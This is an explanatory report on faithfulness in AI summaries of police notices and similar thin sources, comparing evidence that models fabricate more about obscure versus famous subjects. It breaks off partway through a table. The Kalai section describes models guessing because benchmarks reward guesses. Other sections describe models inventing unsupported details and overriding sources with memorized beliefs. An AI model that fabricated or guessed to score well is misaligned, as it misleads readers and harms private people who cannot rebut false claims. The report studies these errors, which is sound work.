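# Faithful AI summaries of thin sources about little-known people and events

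## What a faithful summary is, and what makes a source thin or its subject unknown

A summary is a shorter version of a document that keeps what matters. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a lot of summaries, and some local newsrooms use them on police notices, council minutes and press advisories. Hardly anyone has written about many of the people and places in those documents. During training, a model processes text about presidents and capital cities many times, but a woman named in a police notice and the town she lives in may not appear in that text at all.

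Researchers disagree about how a subject's obscurity affects the summary. One view is that models invent more about subjects missing from their training data. Another is that famous subjects are riskier, because information about them from the training data gets into the text. It is also possible that neither effect matters much, and that the trouble comes from asking for a long text when the source holds only a few facts. Distinguishing these explanations requires careful definitions, starting with "accurate", which has two meanings.

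### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source, meaning the text being summarized, supports every statement in it. A summary is factual if every statement in it is true, regardless of what the source contains. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats this as a standard distinction in the field. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human judgments of summaries, gives a usable rule for judging faithfulness: a sentence passes only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, each factual claim in it. The sentence may reword the source but may not add a reasonable guess, and graders should fail it if they are in doubt.

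A summary can be factual without being faithful. A BBC article reported that a dog walker had found an abandoned panther chameleon at Marl Park. BART, a summarization model of the time, wrote that the animal was found in "a Cardiff park". Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked the place up and found that Cardiff was right. The summary was still unfaithful, because nobody could have inferred the city from the article.

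The reverse case is more serious. On May 25, 2020, Minneapolis police announced George Floyd's death in a press release headlined "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". Axios' *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder* (2021) reprints the full text. Police wrote that a forgery suspect resisted officers, who handcuffed him, noticed that he seemed to be in medical distress and called an ambulance. They also wrote that nobody had used a weapon. McCarthy (2021), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared the release line by line with the trial evidence. The police had left out that officer Derek Chauvin, whom a jury later convicted of murder, knelt on Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes, and that another officer had pointed a gun at Floyd.

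Suppose a model had summarized the release that night as "A man died after a medical incident during an encounter with Minneapolis police; nobody used a weapon." The summary would have been badly wrong even though the release supported every word. Opening with "Police said" would have made it slightly more accurate, but readers would still have gotten the same false picture.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes the strict view that a summarizer should report a claim as written, even when the claim is wrong. It allows a disclaimer if the disclaimer is separate from the summary and readers can recognize it as one. On that night in May, a model had no way to detect such errors anyway.

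### Misreadings and added details

Here is an invented police notice about an invented resident of an invented town:

> At about 6:40 p.m. on Tuesday, March 3, a pickup truck struck a parked car outside the public library on Alder Street in Dunsett Falls. The driver was Marta Ostrell, 58, of Dunsett Falls. An ambulance took her passenger to hospital with a wrist injury. Ostrell was unhurt. Police have filed no charges and ask witnesses to come forward.

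It runs to 59 words and contains nine facts, give or take how one splits them:

1. The crash happened at about 6:40 p.m. on Tuesday, March 3.
2. A pickup truck struck a parked car.
3. This was outside the public library on Alder Street in Dunsett Falls.
4. The driver was Marta Ostrell.
5. Ostrell is 58 and lives in Dunsett Falls.
6. An ambulance took her passenger to hospital with a wrist injury.
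7. Ostrell was unhurt.
8. Police have filed no charges.
9. Police ask witnesses to come forward.

A faithful summary might read: "A pickup truck driven by Marta Ostrell, 58, hit a parked car outside the Dunsett Falls library on Tuesday evening. Her passenger went to hospital with a wrist injury, and police have filed no charges." This omits facts 7 and 9, which is fine because a summary is meant to leave out some details. The word "evening" is not in the notice, but it follows from the stated time of 6:40 p.m. "Her pickup truck" would be unfaithful, because nothing in the notice shows who owns the truck.

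Another summary might read, "Marta Ostrell, 58, went to hospital with a wrist injury after a pickup truck hit a parked car outside the Dunsett Falls library." Every detail comes from the notice, but the summary attributes the passenger's injury to the driver, contrary to facts 6 and 7. This is a misreading error, a statement that contradicts or garbles the source.

Another summary might say, "Marta Ostrell, 58, lost control of a pickup truck on an icy road and hit a parked car outside the Dunsett Falls library." The notice neither mentions nor rules out ice or a loss of control. This is an added-detail error, a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. An unsupported statement is also a fabrication if it is false or if nobody can verify it. "Cardiff" was an added detail but not a fabrication.

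The distinction dates from about 2020, when Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided hallucinations, the field's word for content the source doesn't support, into "intrinsic" ones (misreadings) and "extrinsic" ones (added details). Three annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system misread this and called Khan a "former London mayor". Another added a detail by giving Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

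Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one error, and added details were far more common than misreadings. The rate for the BBC journalists' own sentences was 77%, because the dataset used the articles' introductory sentences as "summaries", and journalists often put facts there that they did not repeat further down. Models trained on some 200,000 such pairs learned to add facts that were not in the text they were given. These rates are dated, and they reflect the training examples as much as the models.

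The meanings of these terms have since shifted. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes extrinsic hallucinations as text inconsistent with the training data, which differs from text the source doesn't support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

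An older argument is about whether added details are errors at all. Maynez and colleagues accepted them where they were true and improved the summary. Cao and colleagues agreed, and gave the example of an article that had only "Mr Juncker" and a summary that had "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries. About 30% were added details, and slightly more than half of those were true.

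This seems fair for Juncker but much less so for Marta Ostrell, because hardly anyone could confirm an extra detail about her. When Cao and colleagues found nothing online to prove or disprove an addition, they labelled it non-factual. Under that rule, almost anything a model adds about a private person counts as fabrication, even if it is true. A comparison of fabrication rates between famous and unknown people will therefore be biased toward higher rates for unknown people, even if models behave the same way with both. Counting every added detail, true or not, avoids this problem.

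### How a model writes a summary

A language model, as *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out, assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by picking one token at a time. For a summary, each pick comes from

p(next token | source document, instructions, summary so far)

that is, from the probability of each possible next token given everything already on the page. The source document affects these numbers because it is part of what comes before. Stored knowledge, meaning what the model retains from training, affects them too, because training is what taught the model to turn text into probabilities in the first place. There is no separate step at which the model consults its memory and could decline to. If many crash reports in the training data mention icy roads, then "icy" is a likely word in a sentence about a crash in early March, whatever the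 notice contains.

A model's prior is what it would be likely to write without a source document. To measure it, Cao and colleagues blanked out a name in a summary and computed the name's probability given only the rest of the summary. They then computed the probability again with the article supplied. With the article, names it supported had an average probability of 0.76. Among names it didn't support, true ones averaged 0.60, while false or unverifiable ones tended to have low probabilities, at least in that system, and averaged 0.13.

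A knowledge conflict occurs when the source document and a model's stored knowledge disagree. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* with the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort". If a model is given that sentence and asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are, what it retains about the two enemies conflicts with the sentence. If the names are Susie and Alia instead, the model has little to go on except the hug. In one small model they examined closely, the supplied text shifted answers less for names that were common in the training data. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) raises the same concern about well-known books, where what a model already retains can interfere with the supplied text.

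Zahraei and colleagues tested newer models with 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one document and contradicted them in the other. Every model summarized the contradicting version less faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points when given a plain request for a summary. The gap was close to zero on questions where the models held no confident belief. The documents covered subjects such as health, science and mathematics, so applying these results to a car crash in a small town requires some inference. A model presumably has no confident belief about Marta Ostrell that would lead it to contradict the notice, but the results don't show whether it would fill gaps in the notice.

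### Thin sources and low-coverage subjects

A thin source has few facts for the length or kind of text that someone wants from it. The nine facts in the notice about the Dunsett Falls crash are plenty for a two-sentence summary. If an editor asks for a 400-word news story, the same notice is very thin, and the model has to stop early, repeat itself or add something the notice doesn't contain. That story would be nearly seven times as long as the notice, whereas in *MeetingBank* (2023), a collection of city council meetings, the average transcript segment is about 33 times as long as its summary.

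A low-coverage subject is a person, place or event that appears rarely or never in the model's training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this sort of low-frequency information "long-tail knowledge". Most subjects fall in this long tail. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia after labelling which people, places and things each passage mentions. Rarely and moderately mentioned subjects made up 99.7% of the total, which doesn't count subjects that Wikipedia never mentions. Their models answered 66% of factual questions when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training data, but 7.4% of questions overall.

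How often the two appeared together predicted a correct answer better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page did. So coverage varies from fact to fact, even for one person: a model may retain a great deal about a president and nothing about what the president did this morning. (The largest of these models had one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages themselves should not carry over.)

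Thin sources and low-coverage subjects often turn up together, which is probably why people confuse them. But all four combinations exist:

| | Well-covered subject | Low-coverage subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin source** | A two-sentence wire alert that a president has entered hospital, as the basis for a full article | The Dunsett Falls police notice, as the basis for a full article |
| **Full source** | The transcript of a president's two-hour press conference, for a one-paragraph summary | A 200-page transcript of a village council, for a one-paragraph summary |

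People tend to forget that a source can be long even when its subjects are little known, as with a council transcript. City council meetings in *MeetingBank* last 2.6 hours on average and their transcripts average 28,358 tokens, so a model summarizing one has plenty of facts to draw on, even if the councillors are obscure.

If a model adds unsupported details when it expands the Dunsett Falls notice into a long article, we cannot tell from the error alone whether the cause was the short notice or the unknown woman. Separating the two takes an experiment that changes one and keeps the other the same. An entity replacement test swaps the names, dates or numbers in a document and compares the model's output before and after. Replacing Ostrell with a famous senator changes the subject but still leaves nine facts in the notice. An experimenter could also keep Ostrell as the subject and change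 only the requested length, from 30 words to 400.

### When the subject is a private person

The same error does more harm to some people than to others. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.*, a 1974 libel case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that the first remedy for a falsehood is to contradict it. The majority considered private individuals "more vulnerable to injury" because they have less access to the media than officials and public figures, and so a less realistic chance of contradicting a falsehood. It added that even a rebuttal seldom undoes the damage.

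There are also fewer other accounts of a private person to check a claim against. The Minneapolis press release was discredited because a 17-year-old had filmed Floyd's arrest and posted the video, but nobody filmed the crash outside the Dunsett Falls library. If a summary added that police suspected the driver had been drinking, only Ostrell, her passenger and a few officers would know it was wrong. Everyone else would find it believable, and anyone who searched for her name to check might well find only the summary.

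## The view that unknown subjects bring more fabrication

There are three independent arguments for expecting a model to fabricate more about a little-known person like Marta Ostrell than about a senator. First, a model with little information may fall back on words that are common everywhere. Second, a guess about an unknown woman is less likely to be true than a guess about a famous one. Third, there is a mathematical argument that models make mistakes on facts that appeared only once in their training data.

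### Falling back on common words

Suppose a model summarizing the Dunsett Falls notice has written "A pickup truck hit a parked car in" and should name the town next. The notice gives the name, but the training data did not contain it, whereas "Chicago" appeared there many times.

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, hypothesized that summarizers go wrong when they are uncertain about the next word, because they then put too much probability on words that were frequent in training, whether or not those words relate to the source. They took the idea from research on other language tasks, where models do this especially with kinds of input that were rare in training. This connects the hypothesis to obscure subjects, but van der Poel and colleagues did not sort their articles by how well known the people in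 them were.

They measured uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p(word | source) · log p(word | source)

The sum runs over every word the model could write next, and each probability also depends on the summary so far. The entropy is 0 if one word has all the probability, and log N if N words are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely words and 3.6 for 37.

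Ordinarily a summarizer looks for words with a high log p(word | source). Van der Poel and colleagues changed the score, but only where entropy reaches a threshold:

score(word) = log p(word | source) − λ · log p(word without source)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that has the summary so far but not the article, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the subtraction raises every word's score, much more for rare words than for common ones.

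Here is the rule at work on the Dunsett Falls sentence, with invented probabilities, λ = 0.1 and the town's name treated as one word:

| Next word | Probability with source | Probability without source | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 | −1.04 |
| Dunsett Falls | 0.28 | 0.001 | −1.27 | −0.58 |

Ordinary decoding picks Chicago by a small margin, while the adjusted score picks the correct town, Dunsett Falls. The adjusted score favors words that the source makes more likely, and the notice makes "Dunsett Falls" 280 times as likely as it would otherwise be, but "Chicago" only 1.5 times as likely. The adjusted score would still pick the town if its probability given the source were 0.18, but below that it would pick Chicago.

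All of this assumes that the rule switches on, which happens only when the entropy is above a threshold. Van der Poel and colleagues settled on roughly 3.6 for both of their models. The two names take up 0.58 of the probability. If 1,000 other words share the remaining 0.42 evenly, the entropy is about 4.0 and the rule switches on. If only two other words share it, the entropy is about 1.4, the rule stays off, and the summary puts the crash in Chicago.

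The rule is used sparingly because at λ = 1 the score becomes pointwise mutual information, which depends only on how many times more likely the source makes a word. A very unlikely word, with a probability of 0.001 given the notice and 0.000001 without it, would then score higher than the town's name, because the notice makes that word 1,000 times more likely and the town's name only 280 times. Van der Poel and colleagues found that using this score at every word lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, by 3.13%. Using it only where the model was uncertain lowered ROUGE-L by a little under 1%. For one of the two models, they tuned λ to 0.13.

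Their evidence for the hypothesis comes from the 500 BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They used two models, a small one trained only on BBC articles and BART, the model from the chameleon example. In one model, entropy averaged 3.1 at the first word of an unsupported stretch and 2.4 at supported words. In the other, it averaged 4.2 at the first word and 3.7 or 3.8 at supported words. The paper's text and one of its tables differ on which pair belongs to which model. If the logarithms are natural, 3.1 against 2.4 is roughly the gap between an even choice among 23 words and one among 11. After the first word of an unsupported stretch, entropy fell back to about its usual level. So high entropy might warn that an invention is starting, but the model produces the rest of the invented phrase with ordinary confidence.

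Van der Poel and colleagues made these measurements by running summaries written by BBC journalists through the models to see how predictable each word was. They therefore found that the models were unsure where a journalist had added something from outside the article. That is hardly surprising, and it is a weaker result than showing that models are unsure where they invent things themselves.

The rule itself did little to improve faithfulness. One automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the small model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. Another fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the small model and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. Van der Poel and colleagues trusted the first measure more because its checker was trained on BBC summaries, but they did not have human judges to check the results. One of their sample articles is the kind of local story this report covers. A drunk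 driver in Wales had killed Alwyn Pritchard, an off-duty police community support officer, who was riding his motorbike. With the rule on, BART's summary improved because it now called the culprit a "drink-driver", but the small model's summary said he had crashed into a car and killed "a couple".

These were small models trained for a single task, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the link between uncertainty and error has held up in newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, gave language models a passage and a question that the passage answers. On a normalized scale, entropy averaged 0.36 when the model got the answer wrong and 0.29 when it got it right. The two groups overlapped a lot, so entropy alone would be a poor way to detect errors. In 43% of the wrong answers,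 the right word ranked second, third or fourth, with a probability on average only 0.14 below that of the top-ranked word. That is close to the Chicago example, although Huang and colleagues tested question answering rather than summaries.

They also built a correction that boosts relevant words from the passage when the model's predictions are uncertain. It improved exact-match scores by 17.67% in models that had only been pretrained to predict text, and by 2.25% in models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. Perhaps the instruction-trained models make fewer mistakes of this kind to begin with, or the correction works less well on them.

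*Popular but Wrong* (2025) offers some support for the idea that models favor common words. When models answered questions from memory, about 40% to 70% of their wrong answers named someone or something more popular than the correct answer. For instance, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director.

But this mechanism doesn't require an unknown subject. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a summarizer a 2021 CNN article that called Joe Biden president, and it wrote "Vice President Joe Biden". It used the familiar phrase even though Biden is very well known. Likewise, in Du and colleagues' experiment, the supplied text shifted answers less for familiar names. If the fallback is a danger in Marta Ostrell's case, it is presumably for details where a common word would fit the genre, such as the town, the hospital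 or the cause of the crash.

### How often a guess is true

The argument about guesses holds even if the model behaves the same way with unknown people as with well-known ones, as long as its guesses about unknown people are wrong more often.

Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 details in BART's summaries and found that 862 were not in the source articles. Of these, 441 (51%) were true and 421 were false or impossible to verify. That is a high share of true additions, and many of them seem to have come from the BBC articles in BART's training set. The true additions that best fitted this explanation appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar BBC training articles, compared with 0.77 times in the ten most similar articles from a CNN and Daily Mail collection. BART could presumably supply Jean-Claude Juncker's first name because other stories about him contained it.

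No other story mentions Marta Ostrell. If a model supplies an occupation for her, it can draw only on what people in crash reports are usually like. So if a model adds details as often for unknown subjects as for known ones, fewer of those details should be true. This is an inference, because Cao and colleagues did not compare known subjects with unknown ones.

The size of the effect can be roughly estimated. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted subjects into three groups by popularity and found that the facts models recalled were correct 52% of the time for the most popular group and 5% for the least popular. If BART had added the same 862 details to stories about unknown people, and 5% had been true, about 819 would have been false or unverifiable instead of 421. That would be 29% of everything checked instead of 15%, even though the model added details just as often.

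The drop in accuracy varies from model to model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of recalled facts that were correct rose from 37% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed between 43% and 46% at every level of popularity. Even the least popular subjects had a Wikidata entry, which Ostrell wouldn't have, so these figures may understate the drop for someone like her.

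The effect should also be limited to details about the particular person or place, because a generic detail like "Police are investigating" is as likely to be true in Dunsett Falls as in Washington. The effect disappears from a count of all added details, true or false.

Models may not add as many details about unknown subjects as about known ones. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 made-up species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they did not know one. On average, they answered "NA" 66% of the time and invented an answer 34% of the time, but the rate of invention ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. With some models, then, an unfamiliar name leads to less guessing. A model writing a summary has no "NA" option, but it can leave out a detail it does not know.

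### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that errors about rare facts follow from the way pretraining works, even if the training data contains no mistakes. Their main example is birthdays. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model can't work out when someone was born the way it can work out how to spell a word it has rarely seen.

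Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear many times in the training data, while others appear once, perhaps in an obituary. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share to estimate the chance that the next birthday to come up is absent from the data. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, so it will state dates about as often as the text does, even for people whose birthdays were not in the data. Those dates will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

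The exact statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples that appear only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in the text. For s = 0.20 and a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about one percentage point, which leaves 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues derive this kind of bound by turning the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting, and no classifier can sort true birthdays from false ones without having met them.

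An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no such statistical pressure towards error for facts that tend to appear more than once. This makes the result seem especially relevant to local news. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) names "town meeting notes" as a likely source of facts that appear only once.

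However, the bound covers models straight after pretraining. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong, and later training is supposed to teach models to give that answer when they should. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes another approach, which reduced hallucination by deliberately increasing δ so that the model concentrates on facts it has learned well.

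Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess because of how developers test them. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a random guess at Ostrell's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose almost a whole point on average. For a summarizer, the equivalent of "I don't know" is leaving out the cause of the crash. Kalai and colleagues studied questions, so applying their explanation to summaries is speculation.

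### What changes when the model has the text

A summarizer can copy Ostrell's age, 58, from the notice instead of recalling it. Copying from a document is a regular pattern that a model can learn from many examples, so in this respect it is more like spelling than like recalling birthdays. Kalai and colleagues themselves explain at least some errors about text in the prompt differently, attributing models' miscounts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to the way models split text into tokens.

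In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) come close to testing how supplied text affects fabrication. They gave three commercial models hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical concepts. When the models produced codes from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist. When the prompt listed five candidate codes for each term, GPT-5.2 invented none, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented one each.

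Rarity hardly mattered either, even when models answered from memory. The correlation between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. This is some evidence against the idea that obscurity causes fabrication, but Born and colleagues counted only codes that don't exist, so they would have missed any case where a model gave a rare disease the real code of a common one. They also estimated how common each concept was from hospital records, which may not reflect how common it was in the training data.

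Even with the candidates supplied, only 16% to 20% of the codes the models assigned matched the reference answers, perhaps in part because the five candidates did not always include the right code. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to help prepare the reference answers, so the accuracy figures deserve some suspicion. The count of invented codes is more reliable, since anyone can look up whether a code exists.

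If this carries over to news, Ostrell's obscurity should rarely cause a model to get her age wrong. Errors would come from details the notice leaves out, such as the passenger's name, the hospital or the cause of the crash. A model that fills in one of these is relying on memory again, and Kalai and colleagues warn that supplying documents does not remove the incentive to guess when the documents lack the answer. A notice about a senator's crash has gaps too, but a model might fill some of them correctly, such as the senator's age or home state, whereas almost anything specific it adds about Ostrell will be wrong. For summaries, then, the argument from facts that appear only once is mostly about how often a model's guesses are right.

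## The view that well-known subjects are the greater danger

Suppose the driver in the Dunsett Falls crash were a famous senator who turned 58 last week. The notice gives her age as 58, but nearly everything in the training data gives a lower number, so a model might write 57. It can't make that mistake with Marta Ostrell, because it has no other age for her. Knowing about the senator helps the model when it fills a gap in the notice, but it can also lead the model to replace details the notice does contain.

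People who worry more about famous subjects can argue from this that a model can override a source only where it has stored something different, and it has stored nothing about Ostrell. The summarizer that called President Biden "Vice President" could make that error only because Biden was famous.

### Swapping the answer in a document

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used entity replacement to create conflicts between a passage and what a model had already learned. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer throughout the passage, usually with another of the same type. One passage reported that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

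They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gave the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 48 and some other answer to 32, the ratio would be 20/68, or 29%. The other answers could be strange. When one altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

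The ratio depended heavily on what T5, a Google model, had been trained on. After training on a set of general-knowledge questions, it had a ratio of 29.5% on altered passages for those same questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% if the answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% if they had not. The 1.5% supports the idea that a model with no memorized answer follows the passage. But it does not fully test obscurity, because those answers could have been in the web text T5 was trained on earlier.

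Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. On practised questions, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion. But this reliance was easy to reduce through training. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data, the ratio on practised questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

They also tested popularity, but that of the name they wrote into the passage, measured by Wikipedia page views. On questions with familiar answers, T5 accepted popular substitutes more readily. When the substitute was obscure, it more often gave the original answer or a third one. On questions with new answers, popularity predicted little.

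This result counts against the view that unknown names are safe. If a press release announces that Marta Ostrell has replaced a well-known mayor, the mayor's fame and Ostrell's obscurity could both make a model more likely to use the mayor's name by mistake.

### Summaries with and without the source

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, looked for words in summaries that a model could have written from memory. They ran BART, the model that put the chameleon in a Cardiff park, with the article and again without it, and compared the probabilities of each next word. They also ran a version of BART without any training in summarization, which had only the summary so far. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as

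D(P, Q) = Σ |p(word) − q(word)|

This is 0 if the two sets are identical and 2 if they share no words. Xu and Durrett concluded that a word barely depended on the article if both versions without the article came within 0.5 of the full summarizer.

In summaries of BBC articles, 17.6% of words met that test, while 69.6% clearly needed the article. About half of the 17.6% were prepositions and words like "the", which have little to do with the subject. Others were parts of famous names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a summary about the London mayoral race, BART gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 after "Sadiq", even without the article. It would have had no basis for predicting "Ostrell" after "Marta" without the notice.

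"Khan" was correct. The experiment shows which words BART could have produced without the article, but it doesn't show that BART didn't use the article.

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found summaries that contradicted the article. To test whether summarizers treat men and women differently, they made 20 versions of each of 683 old newswire articles, changing the first names, pronouns and titles but not the surnames. Some summaries put the original name back. Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Richard Nixon were among the names that three Llama 2 chat models most often wrote without support from the altered article.

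That list also includes cases where an article gave only a surname and the model supplied the first name, so restored names have no separate rate. They were probably rare. From 13,660 altered articles, the largest Llama 2 model produced 285 unsupported names that Steen and Markert could classify as male or female, about two per hundred articles. The unchanged surnames presumably made names easier to restore, since "Gorbachev" suggests one man whatever first name comes before it.

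Some of the memorized names had no connection to the story. BART's BBC training summaries often began "In our series of letters from African journalists", and Xu and Durrett found that BART had memorized parts of the phrase. In Steen and Markert's experiment, BART used versions of it to credit articles to people who had not written them. Farai Sevenzo's name appeared 352 times without support. This kind of error could occur even if the article were about an unknown person.

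### Tests on newer models

These models are all obsolete. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five much newer models on 450 questions about subjects from obscure to famous. Each question came after a sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Fame made almost no difference for four of the five models. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the sentence 95% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 72% for the most popular third.

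A subject's popularity mattered more when the model had already answered from memory before it received the contradicting sentence. In that case, Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models kept their original answers more often for popular subjects. Llama followed the sentence 84.6% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 53.8% for the most popular third.

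Summarizing a police notice is more like the first setup, because the model receives the notice without first being asked for its own version of events. A reporter who chats with a model about a senator and then pastes in a press release would be closer to the second.

Jeripity Venkata tested only short answers, though. In the summarization experiment by Zahraei and colleagues described earlier, every model was less faithful to documents that contradicted its beliefs.

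Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a simpler test on 31 models, most of them small. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Seventeen of the models gave memorized answers clearly more often for countries that people write about often. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much text may have stored even rarely mentioned countries well, or that their measure of frequency did not match the training data. Either way, even the least-mentioned countries are better known than Dunsett Falls.

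Their results for book authors are closer to her case. When a prompt named a false author, the smaller models almost never answered with the true one. This was because they could not name the author even without the false statement, not because they had learned to trust the text they were given.

The wording of the request also had a large effect. In one Qwen3 model, switching from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. All 31 models followed the text more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, which is more encouraging for summaries. These results don't show whether unfamiliar names make a document harder to read. *MemoReason* (2026) approaches that question by replacing familiar names with fictitious ones.

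### Summarizing a famous book from memory

A model has stored enough about some subjects to summarize them without a source. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* describes a test with 25 classics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of every book from its title and author alone, and five from the full text. For the full-text summaries, they were told not to use prior knowledge of the book. Both models then judged all 25 pairings of a memory summary with a full-text summary for each book. A win for memory counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so a book could score from −25 to 25.

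On average, the full text won for both writers and both judges, and many books scored below −20. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25. *Ulysses* scored above zero in most cases, and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is almost half a million words long, scored above 20 in some cases.

Poor reading explains part of this. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, perhaps because they went chapter by chapter and the work has so many chapters.

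The judges had to decide which summary was more complete, and their instructions did not mention faithfulness. A memory summary could therefore have gained points for a scene that exists only in a film version. The scores also can't measure how much of the full-text summaries came from memory, because a correct plot point looks the same whether the model read it or remembered it. The scores do show that a model can remember a famous text in enough detail to draw on memory instead of the source, which it could not do with the Dunsett Falls notice.

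### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

A model has stored a little about people who fall between the senator and Marta Ostrell, such as a county commissioner with a few dozen mentions in the training data. Research on how models process names suggests that these people may be the worst case.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component was active almost exclusively on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan".

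Without any changes, the smallest Gemma 2 chat model declined some questions about unknown subjects. It declined almost all of them when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name component, and far fewer when they removed it. Strengthening the known-name component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

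Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name switches that default off. It declined to answer a question about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when researchers activated the "known answer" signal, it answered that he plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention if it recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, because the name still switches off the refusal.

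Here is how that could make the county commissioner the worst case, using invented numbers for details that a source leaves out:

| Subject | Missing details the model fills in | Share of those that are wrong | Missing details filled in wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous senator | 50% | 50% | 25% |
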